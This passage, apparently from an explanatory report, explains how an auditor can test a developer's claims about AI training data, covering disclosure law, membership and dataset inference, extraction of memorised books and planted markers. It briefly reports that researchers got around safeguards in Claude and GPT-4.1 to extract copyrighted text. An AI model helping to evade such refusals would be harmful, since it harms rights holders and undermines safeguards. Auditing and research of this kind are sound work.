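The scoring rules can favour a false answer. If a provider says it used no synthetic data, the evaluators skip the questions about which models generated it. Hugging Face said it did use synthetic data for SmolLM3, but left out one field and put its contents in the next, so it scored 60% for transparency and 0% for usefulness in that section. A false "no" would have avoided those deductions. Skipping the questions is a reasonable way to grade documentation, since a provider with nothing to report shouldn't lose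 points for a blank field, but an auditor should check any "no" that removes a whole set of questions.

### California's law and xAI's challenge

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, lists what the summary covers: the datasets' sources or owners, purpose, size and copyright status, any personal information, how the developer processed the data, when it collected and first used them, and whether it used synthetic data. The EU form has no separate question about personal information or the date of first use, so a developer's two disclosures can complement each other. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published disclosures under the California law.

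Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law on 29 December 2025. Its main argument is that the law takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment, which restricts the government's power to take private property. The company says that its datasets "are valuable precisely because they are not public" and that publication would destroy that value. Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, quotes the complaint's description of the law as "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak and is unconstitutionally vague.

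In March 2026 a federal district judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He found that xAI had the right to sue but had not shown that it was likely to win on any of its three arguments. This was a preliminary ruling, so the constitutional questions remain open. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 17 March and filed its opening brief on 15 May. California's response was due on 15 July, and supporting briefs from outside groups were due a week later. CAIDP expected a decision before the end of the year.

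The trade-secret argument depends on how detailed a "high-level summary" has to be. A summary such as "public web pages and licensed archives" would be of almost no use to a competitor, but nearly as useless to an auditor. A list of the archives, with sizes and dates, would help both. If the courts uphold the law because it requires only general descriptions, developers will be able to comply without disclosing much that anyone can test.

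### The EU's requests for information

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers.

Two days later, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described two groups of requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety and security, including how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. Separately, the Office asked more than 30 companies how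 they comply with copyright rules. These companies had not published the training-data form or had not replied to informal questions about copyright.

The Commission did not name the companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30, mostly about safety and copyright. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) quotes a speech Virkkunen gave in Dublin on 14 October, in which she said the requests covered issues "such as security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". She did not mention training data in that sentence, although it had been a reason for many of the August letters.

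Constantin also cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after the Office judged the documents they had supplied voluntarily insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked both companies for more information, including how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their practices in response.

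A company must answer a formal request from the Commission. If it doesn't, the Commission can issue a second request and then a fine. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or order the company to take specific measures. A provider that fails to publish a proper summary risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Office does not plan to use these powers to answer a question like the retailer's, so for now the retailer needs its own auditor. According to the Commission's notice, the Office may verify whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but will not check whether specific content was in the training data. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the Commission likewise promises to assess whether summaries conform to the template. Uuk reports that several organisations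 and researchers have urged the EU to develop the capacity to verify providers' claims, because the law's most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves.

### Turning statements into testable claims

The auditor starts by copying every factual statement from the developer's documents into a list, with the document's name, version and date. A sentence often contains several statements. For example, "We trained the agent on licensed data and tested it thoroughly" contains a statement about data and another about testing, and the auditor may be able to confirm only one.

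Next to each statement, the auditor notes what evidence would show it to be false. If no evidence could do so, the statement is too vague to test. Usually it leaves out a detail, such as the model version, the stage of training or the standard for success. "We do not train on customer data" might be true of pre-training but false of fine-tuning, and a developer might not count conversations as "customer data" after removing the names.

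The auditor then compares the statements with other documents, such as the EU summary, the California disclosure, the privacy policy, contracts and older versions of the same document. (The EU form asks for links to earlier versions, which makes changes easier to find.) For example, a developer might answer "no" to the EU question about user data while its privacy policy allows it to train on users' chats. Both can be true, because the developer may never have used that permission, but the auditor can ask whether it did. If two documents contradict each other about the same model, at least one is wrong or out of date. Agreement between documents is much weaker evidence that they are accurate, because the same employee may have written both or copied one from the other.

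Finally, the auditor asks for the record behind each important statement, such as a licence contract, a crawler's log or a file of test results. The best records are ones people made while doing the work, before they knew anyone would audit it. A summary the supplier writes in response to the auditor's question is another statement that needs checking.

The refund agent's product description includes the sentence "We source our training data responsibly and take customers' privacy seriously." The auditor can't test either claim. No document found in the training files would clearly contradict the sentence, because the supplier could still call its methods responsible. Like Microsoft's answer about Phi-4, it describes the company's good conduct but not what the data contains.

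The auditor could ask the supplier to replace it with "The fine-tuning data for version 2.3 of the agent contained no conversations between the retailer and its customers." One such conversation in the fine-tuning files would disprove this. The supplier might add "to our knowledge", which makes the sentence a statement about what the supplier knows. The auditor would then ask how the supplier searched its files and whether that search would have found translated or shortened conversations.

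Even the new sentence covers only part of claim A, which is about all the training data. Another company pre-trained the underlying model, and the supplier may have no way of knowing what data it used. The auditor can read that company's published summary and ask it for more, but may have to report that this part of the claim is unverified. The same applies if the supplier refuses to make its original sentence more precise. A refusal is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the supplier used the conversations.

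A second sentence in the product description is testable: "In March, version 2.3 of the agent reached the decision and amount prescribed by the written refund policy in 92 of 100 requests." It gives the version, the date, the number of requests and the standard for success. It omits how the supplier chose the requests, so the auditor has to find that out before deciding whether the result supports claim B.

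The auditor may already find a problem by comparing documents. If the supplier's release notes give April as the completion date for version 2.3, either the March test used an earlier version or one of the dates is wrong. The auditor would then ask for the test file, with all 100 requests and the agent's answer, the verdict and the time for each. With this file, the auditor can recount the 92 successes and check a sample of the verdicts against the refund policy.

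The auditor should also ask for the results of every other test of that version, because a supplier can report a true result and still mislead. Suppose the agent's real success rate is 87%, below the 90% in claim B. It would still get 92 or more out of 100 right about 8% of the time. If the supplier ran five such tests on separate samples and reported only the best, it would have a 1 − (1 − 0.084)⁵, or about 36%, chance of getting at least one score that high. The sentence in the product description would be accurate and the supporting file would be genuine, but the auditor would not know about the other four tests without asking.

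A result of 92 out of 100 is weak support for claim B, even if the supplier ran only one test, because at that level the verdict depends on what the auditor presumed at the start. The auditor can therefore mark the sentence as confirmed and claim B as still unproven.

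## Testing from outside whether documents were used in training

If the supplier refuses to open its files, or doesn't know what went into the underlying model, the retailer can test the model itself by checking whether it predicts the old customer conversations unusually well. This is a form of membership inference, which means testing whether a given document was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced it for classifiers, including models from Google's and Amazon's commercial training services. Researchers call these tests "attacks" because they can reveal, for example, that somebody's record was in a hospital's dataset.

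### Scoring a single document

Training a model on a text slightly raises the probability the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. If some of that effect survives later weight updates, the model should assign a slightly higher probability to a document it was trained on than to a similar document it wasn't.

Perplexity is the simplest measure of predictability. For a text of L tokens, w₁ to w_L, it is

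PPL = exp( −(1/L) Σ ln p(w_t | w₁ … w_{t−1}) ).

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Low perplexity suggests that the text was in the training data, but it is a poor guide for stock phrases such as "Thank you for contacting us", which almost any model can predict.

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, therefore proposed a score called Min-K%, which ignores the easy tokens. They reasoned that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model finds very improbable, and that a familiar text contains fewer. The score is

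Min-K% = (1/|S|) Σ_{t in S} ln p(w_t | w₁ … w_{t−1}),

where S is the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. A score closer to zero suggests training. In their trials, K = 20 worked best.

Suppose one of the retailer's customers wrote "My teal kettle arrived with a cracked lid on Tuesday", and that each word is one token. The table gives invented probabilities from two models that are identical except that one was trained on this sentence.

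| Token | Model that did not train on it | Model that did |
|---|---|---|
| My | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| teal | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| kettle | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| arrived | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| with | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| cracked | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| lid | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| on | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Tuesday | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Perplexity** | 19.5 | 11.5 |
| **Min-20%** | −5.41 | −3.80 |

In the first column, the ten logarithms add up to −29.7, so their average is −2.97 and the perplexity is e^2.97, or 19.5. Min-20% averages only the two least probable tokens, "teal" and "kettle", which gives (ln 0.001 + ln 0.02)/2 = −5.41. In a real test, the difference between the two models would usually be much smaller.

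The auditor also has only one model, so they see only one of these columns. To judge whether a perplexity of 11.5 is low for a sentence like this, they need comparison documents that resemble the suspected ones but are known to be absent from the training data.

### The date problem

Shi and colleagues chose their comparison documents by date. Their dataset, WikiMIA, contains 394 Wikipedia pages about events after the start of 2023, which older models could not have trained on, and 394 pages from before 2017, which those models probably had trained on. Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72 on this dataset, against 0.67 for perplexity. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen training document scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison document, so 0.5 is chance. In a similar test of GPT-3 on books, with new books from 2023 for comparison, Min-K% had an AUC of 0.88.

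But an article about 2023 also mentions different people and events from one about 2016, and the model may find it harder to predict for that reason alone. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) checked this in *LLM Dataset Inference* by replacing the old Wikipedia pages with others of the same kind that the model had certainly not trained on. Min-K% should have found no difference between two sets of unused pages, but its AUC was still about 0.7. When they compared used and unused Wikipedia pages from the same period, the AUC fell to about 0.5.

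Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested methods that never query a model. They trained a simple classifier to tell WikiMIA's older pages from its newer ones by the words in each page. With at most 5% of newer pages misclassified as older, it identified 94.7% of the older pages, compared with 43.2% for the best published test that queried a model. A program that only looked for dates in the text identified 52.3%. On all eight datasets they examined, a method that didn't query a model beat the best published result, including the result for books on GPT-3.

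Narrowing the gap in dates reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. One of the eight datasets compared scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a file label from a conference whose deadline fell that month.

The retailer could easily make the same mistake by comparing its conversations from 2023 with last month's, since its products, prices and standard greetings will have changed. Das and colleagues' method guards against this with little effort. Before querying the model, the auditor trains a classifier on the words alone. If the classifier can distinguish the suspected conversations from the comparison ones, the auditor looks for better comparison documents. The best are conversations from the same months as the suspected ones that never left the retailer's own systems.

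### Can a score prove that a developer used a document?

Well-matched comparison documents are still not enough for proof, according to Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. Someone who accuses a developer in court has to show that the test rarely accuses the innocent. For a document x, the relevant false positive rate is

FPR = Pr[ the test flags x | the model trained without x ],

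where the probability is over repeated training runs. To measure it directly, the accuser would have to train the model many times without x, which takes the rest of the training data, the developer's exact method and a great deal of money.

Comparison documents measure how often the one existing model gives high scores to other documents. That rate can differ widely from the test's false positive rate, which is how often a model trained without x would give x a high score. Suppose that half of all training runs without x happen to produce a model that predicts x very well, but no run produces a model that predicts any other unused document that well. The test would wrongly accuse the developer half the time, but an estimate from the other documents would put the error rate at zero.

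Maini and colleagues suggested that an author could use unpublished drafts for comparison. Zhang and colleagues object that a finished text differs in quality from its drafts, and that publishing it changes the rest of the web. In their example, J.K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random from a list that also includes "Leo Osborne", and a developer removes every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its training data. The model will still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because it trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about the books. A test that compared the two versions would therefore wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the books themselves.

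Zhang and colleagues make exceptions for random markers or watermarks that an owner plants in advance and for long passages that a model reproduces. For ordinary documents, their argument about proof seems right, but an auditor often needs less than proof, since a suspicious score can justify asking the supplier to search its files. The Harry Potter problem is also milder for private conversations because few people quote or discuss them.

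Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag documents that merely resemble something in the training data. Refund conversations are much alike from one shop to the next, so if the supplier trained on another shop's conversations, the test might wrongly flag the retailer's. The supplier could then discredit the test by demonstrating this error to a judge.

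### How well the strongest tests work

Researchers in a laboratory can retrain the model, unlike an outsider. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. They trained each model on a random half of a pool of web documents, so about half the models had trained on any given document. To test whether a new model had trained on a document, they measured how well it predicted the document and calculated whether that result fitted better with the results of models that had trained on it or of those that hadn't. They used 128 reference models for each test, and doubling the number hardly helped.

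When the tested model had been trained on its data once, as is common in pre-training, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699, depending on the model's size. It was higher when the model was trained on each document more times. The AUC was 0.744 for a model trained twice on half the data, compared with 0.620 for the same design trained once on all of it. For another model, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Fine-tuning often involves several passes over a small dataset, so the retailer has a better chance of detecting its conversations in the supplier's fine-tuning data than in the underlying model's pre-training data.

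For many individual documents, the test's result was close to a coin toss and could change if the model was trained on the same data in a different order. Of the 1,000 documents that the test flagged most strongly, 713 were in the training data and 287 were not. Random guessing would have found about 500. The method costs far more than any outside auditor could spend, and the researchers treat its performance as an upper limit for cheaper tests in the same setting. The models tested were small, so the limit may be different for a commercial model hundreds of times larger.

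### Dataset inference

A weak signal becomes useful when an auditor has many documents. Suppose training on a document raises its score by 0.2 standard deviations. A used document would then outscore an unused one only 56% of the time. But the averages of 1,000 used and 1,000 unused documents would differ by about 4.5 standard errors, a gap that would occur by chance about four times in a million.

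Maini and colleagues built a test on this principle, called dataset inference. The auditor needs a suspected set and a comparison set, and splits each in two. On the first halves, the auditor calculates 52 scores for every document, including perplexity and versions of Min-K%, and fits a linear model to find which scores best separate the two sets. This step matters because a score that works for one type of text may fail for another. The auditor then applies the fitted model to the second halves and uses a t-test to check whether the two sets' average results differ by more than chance would explain.

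Pythia is a family of open models whose training data, the Pile, is public. With 1,000 documents from each set, the test detected Pythia's training data in all 20 parts of the Pile at a threshold of p < 0.1, and it never flagged a set of unused documents.

Those were ideal conditions, because the Pile's creators had set aside comparison documents at random. If the comparison documents are 0.2 standard deviations less predictable for some other reason, such as their date, the same calculation will wrongly indicate, with equal statistical confidence, that the suspect documents were used in training. Adding more documents increases confidence in the wrong result.

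Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested dataset inference in less convenient settings. On text from the Pile, it was right in 28 of 32 cases. They then applied it to three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model with published training data, using two collections of exam-style questions. Each collection has a "training" part and a "test" part, and OLMo 2's developers had used neither for training. The method wrongly flagged the "training" part in all six cases, probably because the two parts differ in difficulty or style. It also missed a set of medical questions in all seven models that had trained on them. Across dataset inference and two other methods, 201 of 335 results were correct.

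One of those other methods tries to replace real comparison documents with alternative endings that a second model writes for the suspected documents. When the second model learned from 2,000 documents, a simple classifier could easily tell its endings from real ones, and only 12 of 32 results were correct. The number rose to 23 when the second model learned from nearly all the text of the relevant type.

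### Using random strings as comparison documents

Some documents contain strings of random characters, such as shortened web addresses or the codes that identify versions of software. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses these strings to avoid the search for comparison documents. An auditor who knows how a string was generated can generate any number of new ones the same way. For each real string, the researchers generated 127 alternatives and ranked all 128 by how strongly the model's probabilities suggested it had trained on them. A real string that the model never trained on is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so if the real strings land near the top too often, the model probably trained on them.

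With 100 real strings per dataset and a threshold of p < 0.01, the test detected all 31 training sets and flagged none of the 7 unused ones. Two of the unused sets had p-values of about 0.07 and 0.08, so at Maini and colleagues' threshold of 0.1 the test would have wrongly flagged both.

This might be the best test for the retailer. If its system gives every return a randomly generated code, and the codes appear in the conversations, the auditor can compare them with codes the system could have issued but didn't. Order numbers that count upwards would not work. The unissued codes must also match the format of the real ones exactly, since the researchers found that small differences, such as in capital letters, caused false accusations. This approach largely avoids the Harry Potter problem, because people don't write articles about return codes. But a code may also appear in a confirmation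 email, so a positive result would not show which document the supplier had used.

### Why most accusations can be wrong

Dataset inference can indicate that somebody trained on a collection, but not which documents they used. One conversation in the training data is enough to make claim A false, so a result for the collection as a whole might satisfy the retailer. But if the retailer has to inform the customers concerned, it needs a list of the conversations used.

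Suppose the retailer tests 1,000 conversations, of which the supplier used 100. The test catches 30% of the used conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will correctly flag 30 conversations and wrongly flag 45 (5% of 900). So 60% of the flagged conversations were not used, although the test's false positive rate is only 5%, because unused conversations are nine times as common as used ones.

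The same result is much better evidence about the collection as a whole. If the supplier had used none of the retailer's conversations, the test would have flagged about 50. Assuming its errors are independent, it would flag 75 or more in fewer than one in a thousand such audits. The retailer could reasonably conclude that the supplier had used some of its conversations, even though most of the entries on its list would be wrong.

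This conclusion depends on the false positive rate being 5%. If the comparison conversations differed slightly from the suspected ones and the true rate was 7.5%, the test would flag about 75 conversations even if the supplier had trained on none of them.

### A framework for documents, collections and lists

In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) test both individual documents and the collection as a whole. They also list the documents that appear to have been used in training, while limiting the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of listed documents that were not used.

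They begin by cutting each document into chunks, because a model may have retained only a few passages of a long text. For every chunk they calculate several scores, such as perplexity and Min-K%, and combine them into one:

e = β₀ + β₁e₁ + β₂e₂ + … + β_d e_d.

The weights β come from a logistic regression on a small set of documents whose status the auditor already knows. The auditor then fixes the weights and compares each chunk with n chunks from documents known to be unused. The chunk's p-value is

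p = (1 + number of comparison chunks that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

To turn chunk p-values into a score for a document with J chunks, the researchers use the Cauchy combination:

T = (1/J) Σ cot(π p_j).

A chunk with a p-value of 0.5 adds nothing to this sum, while a very small p-value adds a great deal. Suppose one of a document's eight chunks has a p-value of 0.001 and the other seven have 0.5. The chunk with 0.001 contributes cot(0.001π), or about 318, so T is about 40, which is very high. Averaging 1 − p over the chunks would give 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. The formula is symmetrical, so a chunk with a p-value of 0.999 would cancel one with 0.001.

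Finally, the auditor calculates a p-value for the document by comparing T with the scores of a separate group of unused documents, using the same counting formula as for chunks. With 99 comparison documents, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.

**The collection-wide test.** The auditor converts every document's T to a number u between 0 and 1, with u = 1/2 − arctan(T)/π, and calculates the energy distance between the suspected and comparison documents:

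E = 2·E|U − V| − E|U − U′| − E|V − V′|.

Here E|U − V| is the average gap in score between a suspected document and a comparison document, and the other two terms are the average gaps within each group. The distance is zero if both groups have the same distribution of scores. The auditor repeatedly shuffles the labels "suspected" and "comparison" and recalculates the distance to see how large it could be by chance. Maini and colleagues' t-test checks for a difference in averages, whereas this test can detect any difference in the distributions. That helps if the supplier used only some of the documents, but it also makes the test sensitive to more kinds of mismatch in the comparison set.

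**The list.** To choose which documents to accuse, Niu and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method from 1995. The auditor sorts the m document p-values from smallest to largest and chooses a limit q for the false discovery rate, say 10%. The auditor then finds the largest rank r for which

p₍ᵣ₎ ≤ (r/m) q

and flags the r documents with the smallest p-values. Suppose that among the retailer's 1,000 conversations the 20th smallest p-value is 0.0018. The limit at that rank is (20/1000) × 0.10 = 0.002, so it passes. If no later one does, the auditor flags 20 conversations. About 0.2% of the 900 unused conversations, or roughly two, would have p-values that small by chance, and two wrong accusations out of 20 is 10%. The limit holds on average over many audits, so a particular list can be worse.

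The retailer would need many comparison conversations for this, because a p-value can be as low as 0.002 only if there are at least 499 of them. With only 99, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01, which is within the limit only from rank 100 onwards, so the procedure would flag either no conversations or at least 100.

The error limits hold if the documents are exchangeable. For the list, this means that swapping the scores of unused suspected documents with those of comparison documents would not change the joint distribution of scores. The scores may depend on each other, as scores from one model do, but the two groups of documents must not differ systematically by date, topic, length or source. Niu and colleagues also prove that if the probability of any event differs by at most δ between the true joint distribution and an exchangeable one, the error limits rise by at most δ. With q at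 10% and δ at 0.05, up to 15% of accusations could be false on average. However, the auditor cannot measure δ directly without knowing which suspected documents are unused.

### Results of the four case studies

In three of the case studies, the researchers knew the models' training data. They tested pre-training with scientific papers from the Pile, and fine-tuning with Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written educational texts, and HealthCareMagic, a collection of medical questions and answers. For the last two columns, they drew 1,000 collections of 30, 50 or 100 documents, half of them from the training data.

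| Data | Model | AUC | Used documents caught, with 1% false positives | Collections flagged | Used documents listed, with q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Pythia-6.9B, pre-training | 0.76 | 15.6% | about 75–100% | under 10% |
| Cosmopedia | Pythia-2.8B, ten passes of fine-tuning | 0.85 | 15.2% | 96.7–100% | under a third |
| HealthCareMagic | Llama-3.2-3B, two passes of fine-tuning | 0.97 | 53.5% | 100% | about 75% |

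For the scientific papers, Min-K% alone had an AUC of 0.54, so most of the improvement came from combining scores and chunks. Even so, the collection test did far better than the list. When all the papers in a collection came from the training data, the list contained only 11–13% of them. The false discovery rate stayed below 10% in all three main experiments.

For the medical data, the researchers deliberately chose a worse comparison set, with too many long answers. When only 10% of the suspected records came from the training data, more than 10% of the accusations were false. For the retailer, this means that even a mismatch in conversation length could make the list unreliable.

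A negative result only weakly supports claim A. When 10% of the Cosmopedia documents came from the training data, the same share as in the retailer's example, the test flagged only 9.1–26.2% of collections. The test would have more power on a collection of 1,000 conversations than on the 100 or fewer documents in these experiments, but it could still miss a small leak.

The fourth case study used BookTection, a dataset of excerpts from 165 books, to test verdicts on individual books. The dataset treats 105 books published by 2021 as probable training data and 60 from 2023 as unused. The same division by date undermined the early results, and Das and colleagues had already said they expected BookTection to have this flaw. A good score on it would therefore be weak evidence that the framework can detect whether a book was used in training.

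### What access the tests need

All these scores require the probability that the model gives to each token of a text the auditor supplies. Niu and colleagues call this black-box access, but under Casper and colleagues' definitions it is grey-box, because an ordinary user sees only the reply. Newer scores have not removed the requirement. *Gap-K%* (2026), a successor to Min-K%, needs token probabilities as well as the raw values from which the model calculates them. (Tests that use a model's gradients need its weights too.)

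Anyone can calculate token probabilities for a model with public weights, such as Pythia or Llama. OpenAI's interface for GPT-3 supplied them, so Shi and colleagues could score passages from books. Chat products generally return only text. These tests need probabilities for the words the user provides, but some programming interfaces give them only for the words the model writes. Providers change what they offer, so the auditor has to check the interface for the particular model.

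To audit fine-tuning data with Niu and colleagues' framework, an auditor must be able to query the original model as well as the fine-tuned one. The auditor also needs some documents already known to have been used or not used. The researchers suggest that the developer might help to identify these, but an auditor who relies on that help is no longer testing entirely from outside.

*Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a form of dataset inference that uses only the model's written replies. It fails if the developer trained on fewer than half of the suspected documents, so it would not help a retailer if only 100 of its 1,000 suspected conversations had been used. Developers can also weaken the signals that membership inference relies on, and *SoK* (2024) reviews ways to do this for fine-tuned models.

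The refund agent returns only text, so the retailer would probably have to ask the supplier for token probabilities. The supplier could provide them without revealing its training data or weights. But the retailer would then have to trust that the probabilities came from the model in service, which is claim C.

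## Reproduced text, planted markers and leaked test questions

The refund agent returns only text, but a long passage copied from one of the retailer's old conversations would be stronger evidence against claim A than any probability score. Zhang and colleagues accept such passages as proof, along with random markers that an owner planted in advance. Auditors have separate tests for the second half of claim A, that no question from the advertised benchmark was in the training data.

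### Reproduced text

A model has memorised a passage if its weights encode that passage specifically. Researchers speak of extraction when the model then writes the passage out. In the usual test, they take 100 consecutive tokens from a document, give the model the first 50 and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50. One attempt can fail by bad luck, so researchers who have token probabilities often calculate the chance of an exact match instead:

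p = p(w₅₁ | w₁ … w₅₀) × p(w₅₂ | w₁ … w₅₁) × … × p(w₁₀₀ | w₁ … w₉₉).

The probability p is usually tiny. Even if the model gave every correct token a probability of 90%, p would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counts a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. A model almost never predicts 50 tokens of ordinary prose that confidently unless it has memorised them.

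Fifty tokens are about 37 words, and shorter matches are much weaker evidence of memorisation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 from entries dated after its training data ended. When the model had to supply only 10 tokens, it reproduced 7.5% of the training passages but also about 1.8% of the new ones, which it could not have memorised. About a quarter of the apparent extractions could therefore have been good guesses. With 50 tokens, it reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and only one new passage, which turned out to have been in the training data.

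Zhang and colleagues give a rough formula for the risk of a false accusation. If a passage's opening has U plausible continuations, all about equally likely, and the auditor tries P prompts, a model that never trained on the passage would produce it with a probability of at most about P/U. If each of the 50 tokens had only two plausible options, U would be 2⁵⁰, so even a million prompts would leave a risk of about one in a billion. The formula doesn't guarantee a low risk for a legal notice or a shop's standard greeting, because these have very few plausible continuations.

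The auditor also has to make sure that the words did not come from the prompt. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, criticises *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* on this point, which reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. The researchers gave the models a detailed summary of each excerpt, collected 100 replies for each and counted every run of five matching words. But a capable model can produce many five-word matches from the names and events in a summary. The researchers did not repeat the procedure on books published after the models' training, so nobody knows how many of the matches were coincidences. In one check, they treated 19.4% coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* as close to zero, although elsewhere in the paper the same figure would mean that a model had memorised a fifth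 of the book. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* also reports single passages of up to about 460 words, which Cooper accepts as genuine extraction.

**Books in open models.** In their 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues applied the 50-token test to 200 books and 14 models with public weights, moving through each book ten characters at a time. One model, Llama 3.1 70B, was trained on Books3, a collection of pirated books. Passages covering 91% of the first Harry Potter book had at least a 1% chance of an exact match, and passages covering 43% had at least a 50% chance. The researchers also got the model to write out nearly the whole book from its first few words. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel from the same collection, passages with at least a 1% chance covered only 0.38% of the text. The researchers also tested Llama models on four books from 2025, too new to be in the training data, and extracted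 only copyright notices and popular quotations.

**Books in commercial models.** Commercial services usually hide token probabilities and try to block copyrighted passages. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They looked for stretches of output that matched the book in the right order, joined stretches separated by only a few words, and discarded any result with fewer than 100 matching words. They then divided the number of remaining words by the length of the book. For the first Harry Potter book, they found:

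| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

The table does not rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each one and had to get around safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1. Most of their attempts with copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models were trained, and no model got past the first step. Companies have since replaced these models, but the experiment shows that a model's text output alone can establish that a passage was in its training data.

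Reproduced text does not establish which copy the developer used. Microsoft's Phi 4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books but could still complete parts of one, because those parts quoted the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) goes further and treats completion as a poor test of whether a text was in the training data. Cooper and colleagues (2026) reply that this work overlooks near-copies, since a model trained on a slightly different version of a passage has still been trained on its content. The disagreement is partly about what counts as the same text, so an auditor should refer to "this passage or a close copy".

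If a model fails to reproduce a text, the auditor learns almost nothing about whether the model was trained on it. Llama 3.1 70B was trained on both Harry Potter and *Sandman Slim*, but the test recovered almost none of *Sandman Slim*. Safeguards can also hide what a model has memorised. GPT-4.1 refused to continue Harry Potter after the first chapter, but Ahmed and colleagues noticed that it sometimes fulfilled a request it had refused earlier.

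A memorised passage may also be too improbable to appear in practice. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer book by the same author that Llama 3.1 70B could not have trained on. After removing quotations from older works, they took the most predictable passage in the newer book as the limit of what a model can predict without memorising. Passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* exceeded that limit, but passages covering only 12.3% of the book were likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. An auditor who looked only for exact copies in the model's output would have missed the rest. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a way to find near-copies with less computation, by following only the most probable continuations, but this method also needs token probabilities.

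Before testing the refund agent, the auditor has to disconnect its database, since an agent that can look up an old conversation can copy it without having trained on it. If the agent then writes 60 consecutive words of a customer's complaint that the auditor did not supply, the auditor can write, "The model reproduced this passage, so the passage or a close copy was in its training data." This finding contradicts claim A, but does not show whether the supplier or the maker of the underlying model used the conversation, or where they got it. If the agent reproduces nothing, the auditor can write only, "We tried to obtain 1,000 conversations by the following method and obtained none."

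### Planted markers

An owner can get a much more precise result by planting a marker in documents before anyone collects them. The owner draws a random string of characters, adds it to the documents and records it. Later, an auditor checks whether a model gives this string a higher probability than other strings the owner could have drawn.

Suppose the retailer adds a random 12-character code to its conversations. The auditor generates 9,999 other codes in the same way and ranks all 10,000 by the probability that the model gives them. If the model never trained on text containing the retailer's code, that code is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, because all the codes were generated at random in the same way. This holds even if the model gives some codes higher probabilities for unrelated reasons. The chance that the retailer's code ranks in the top k is then k in 10,000, so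 if it comes third, the p-value is 3/10,000, or 0.0003.

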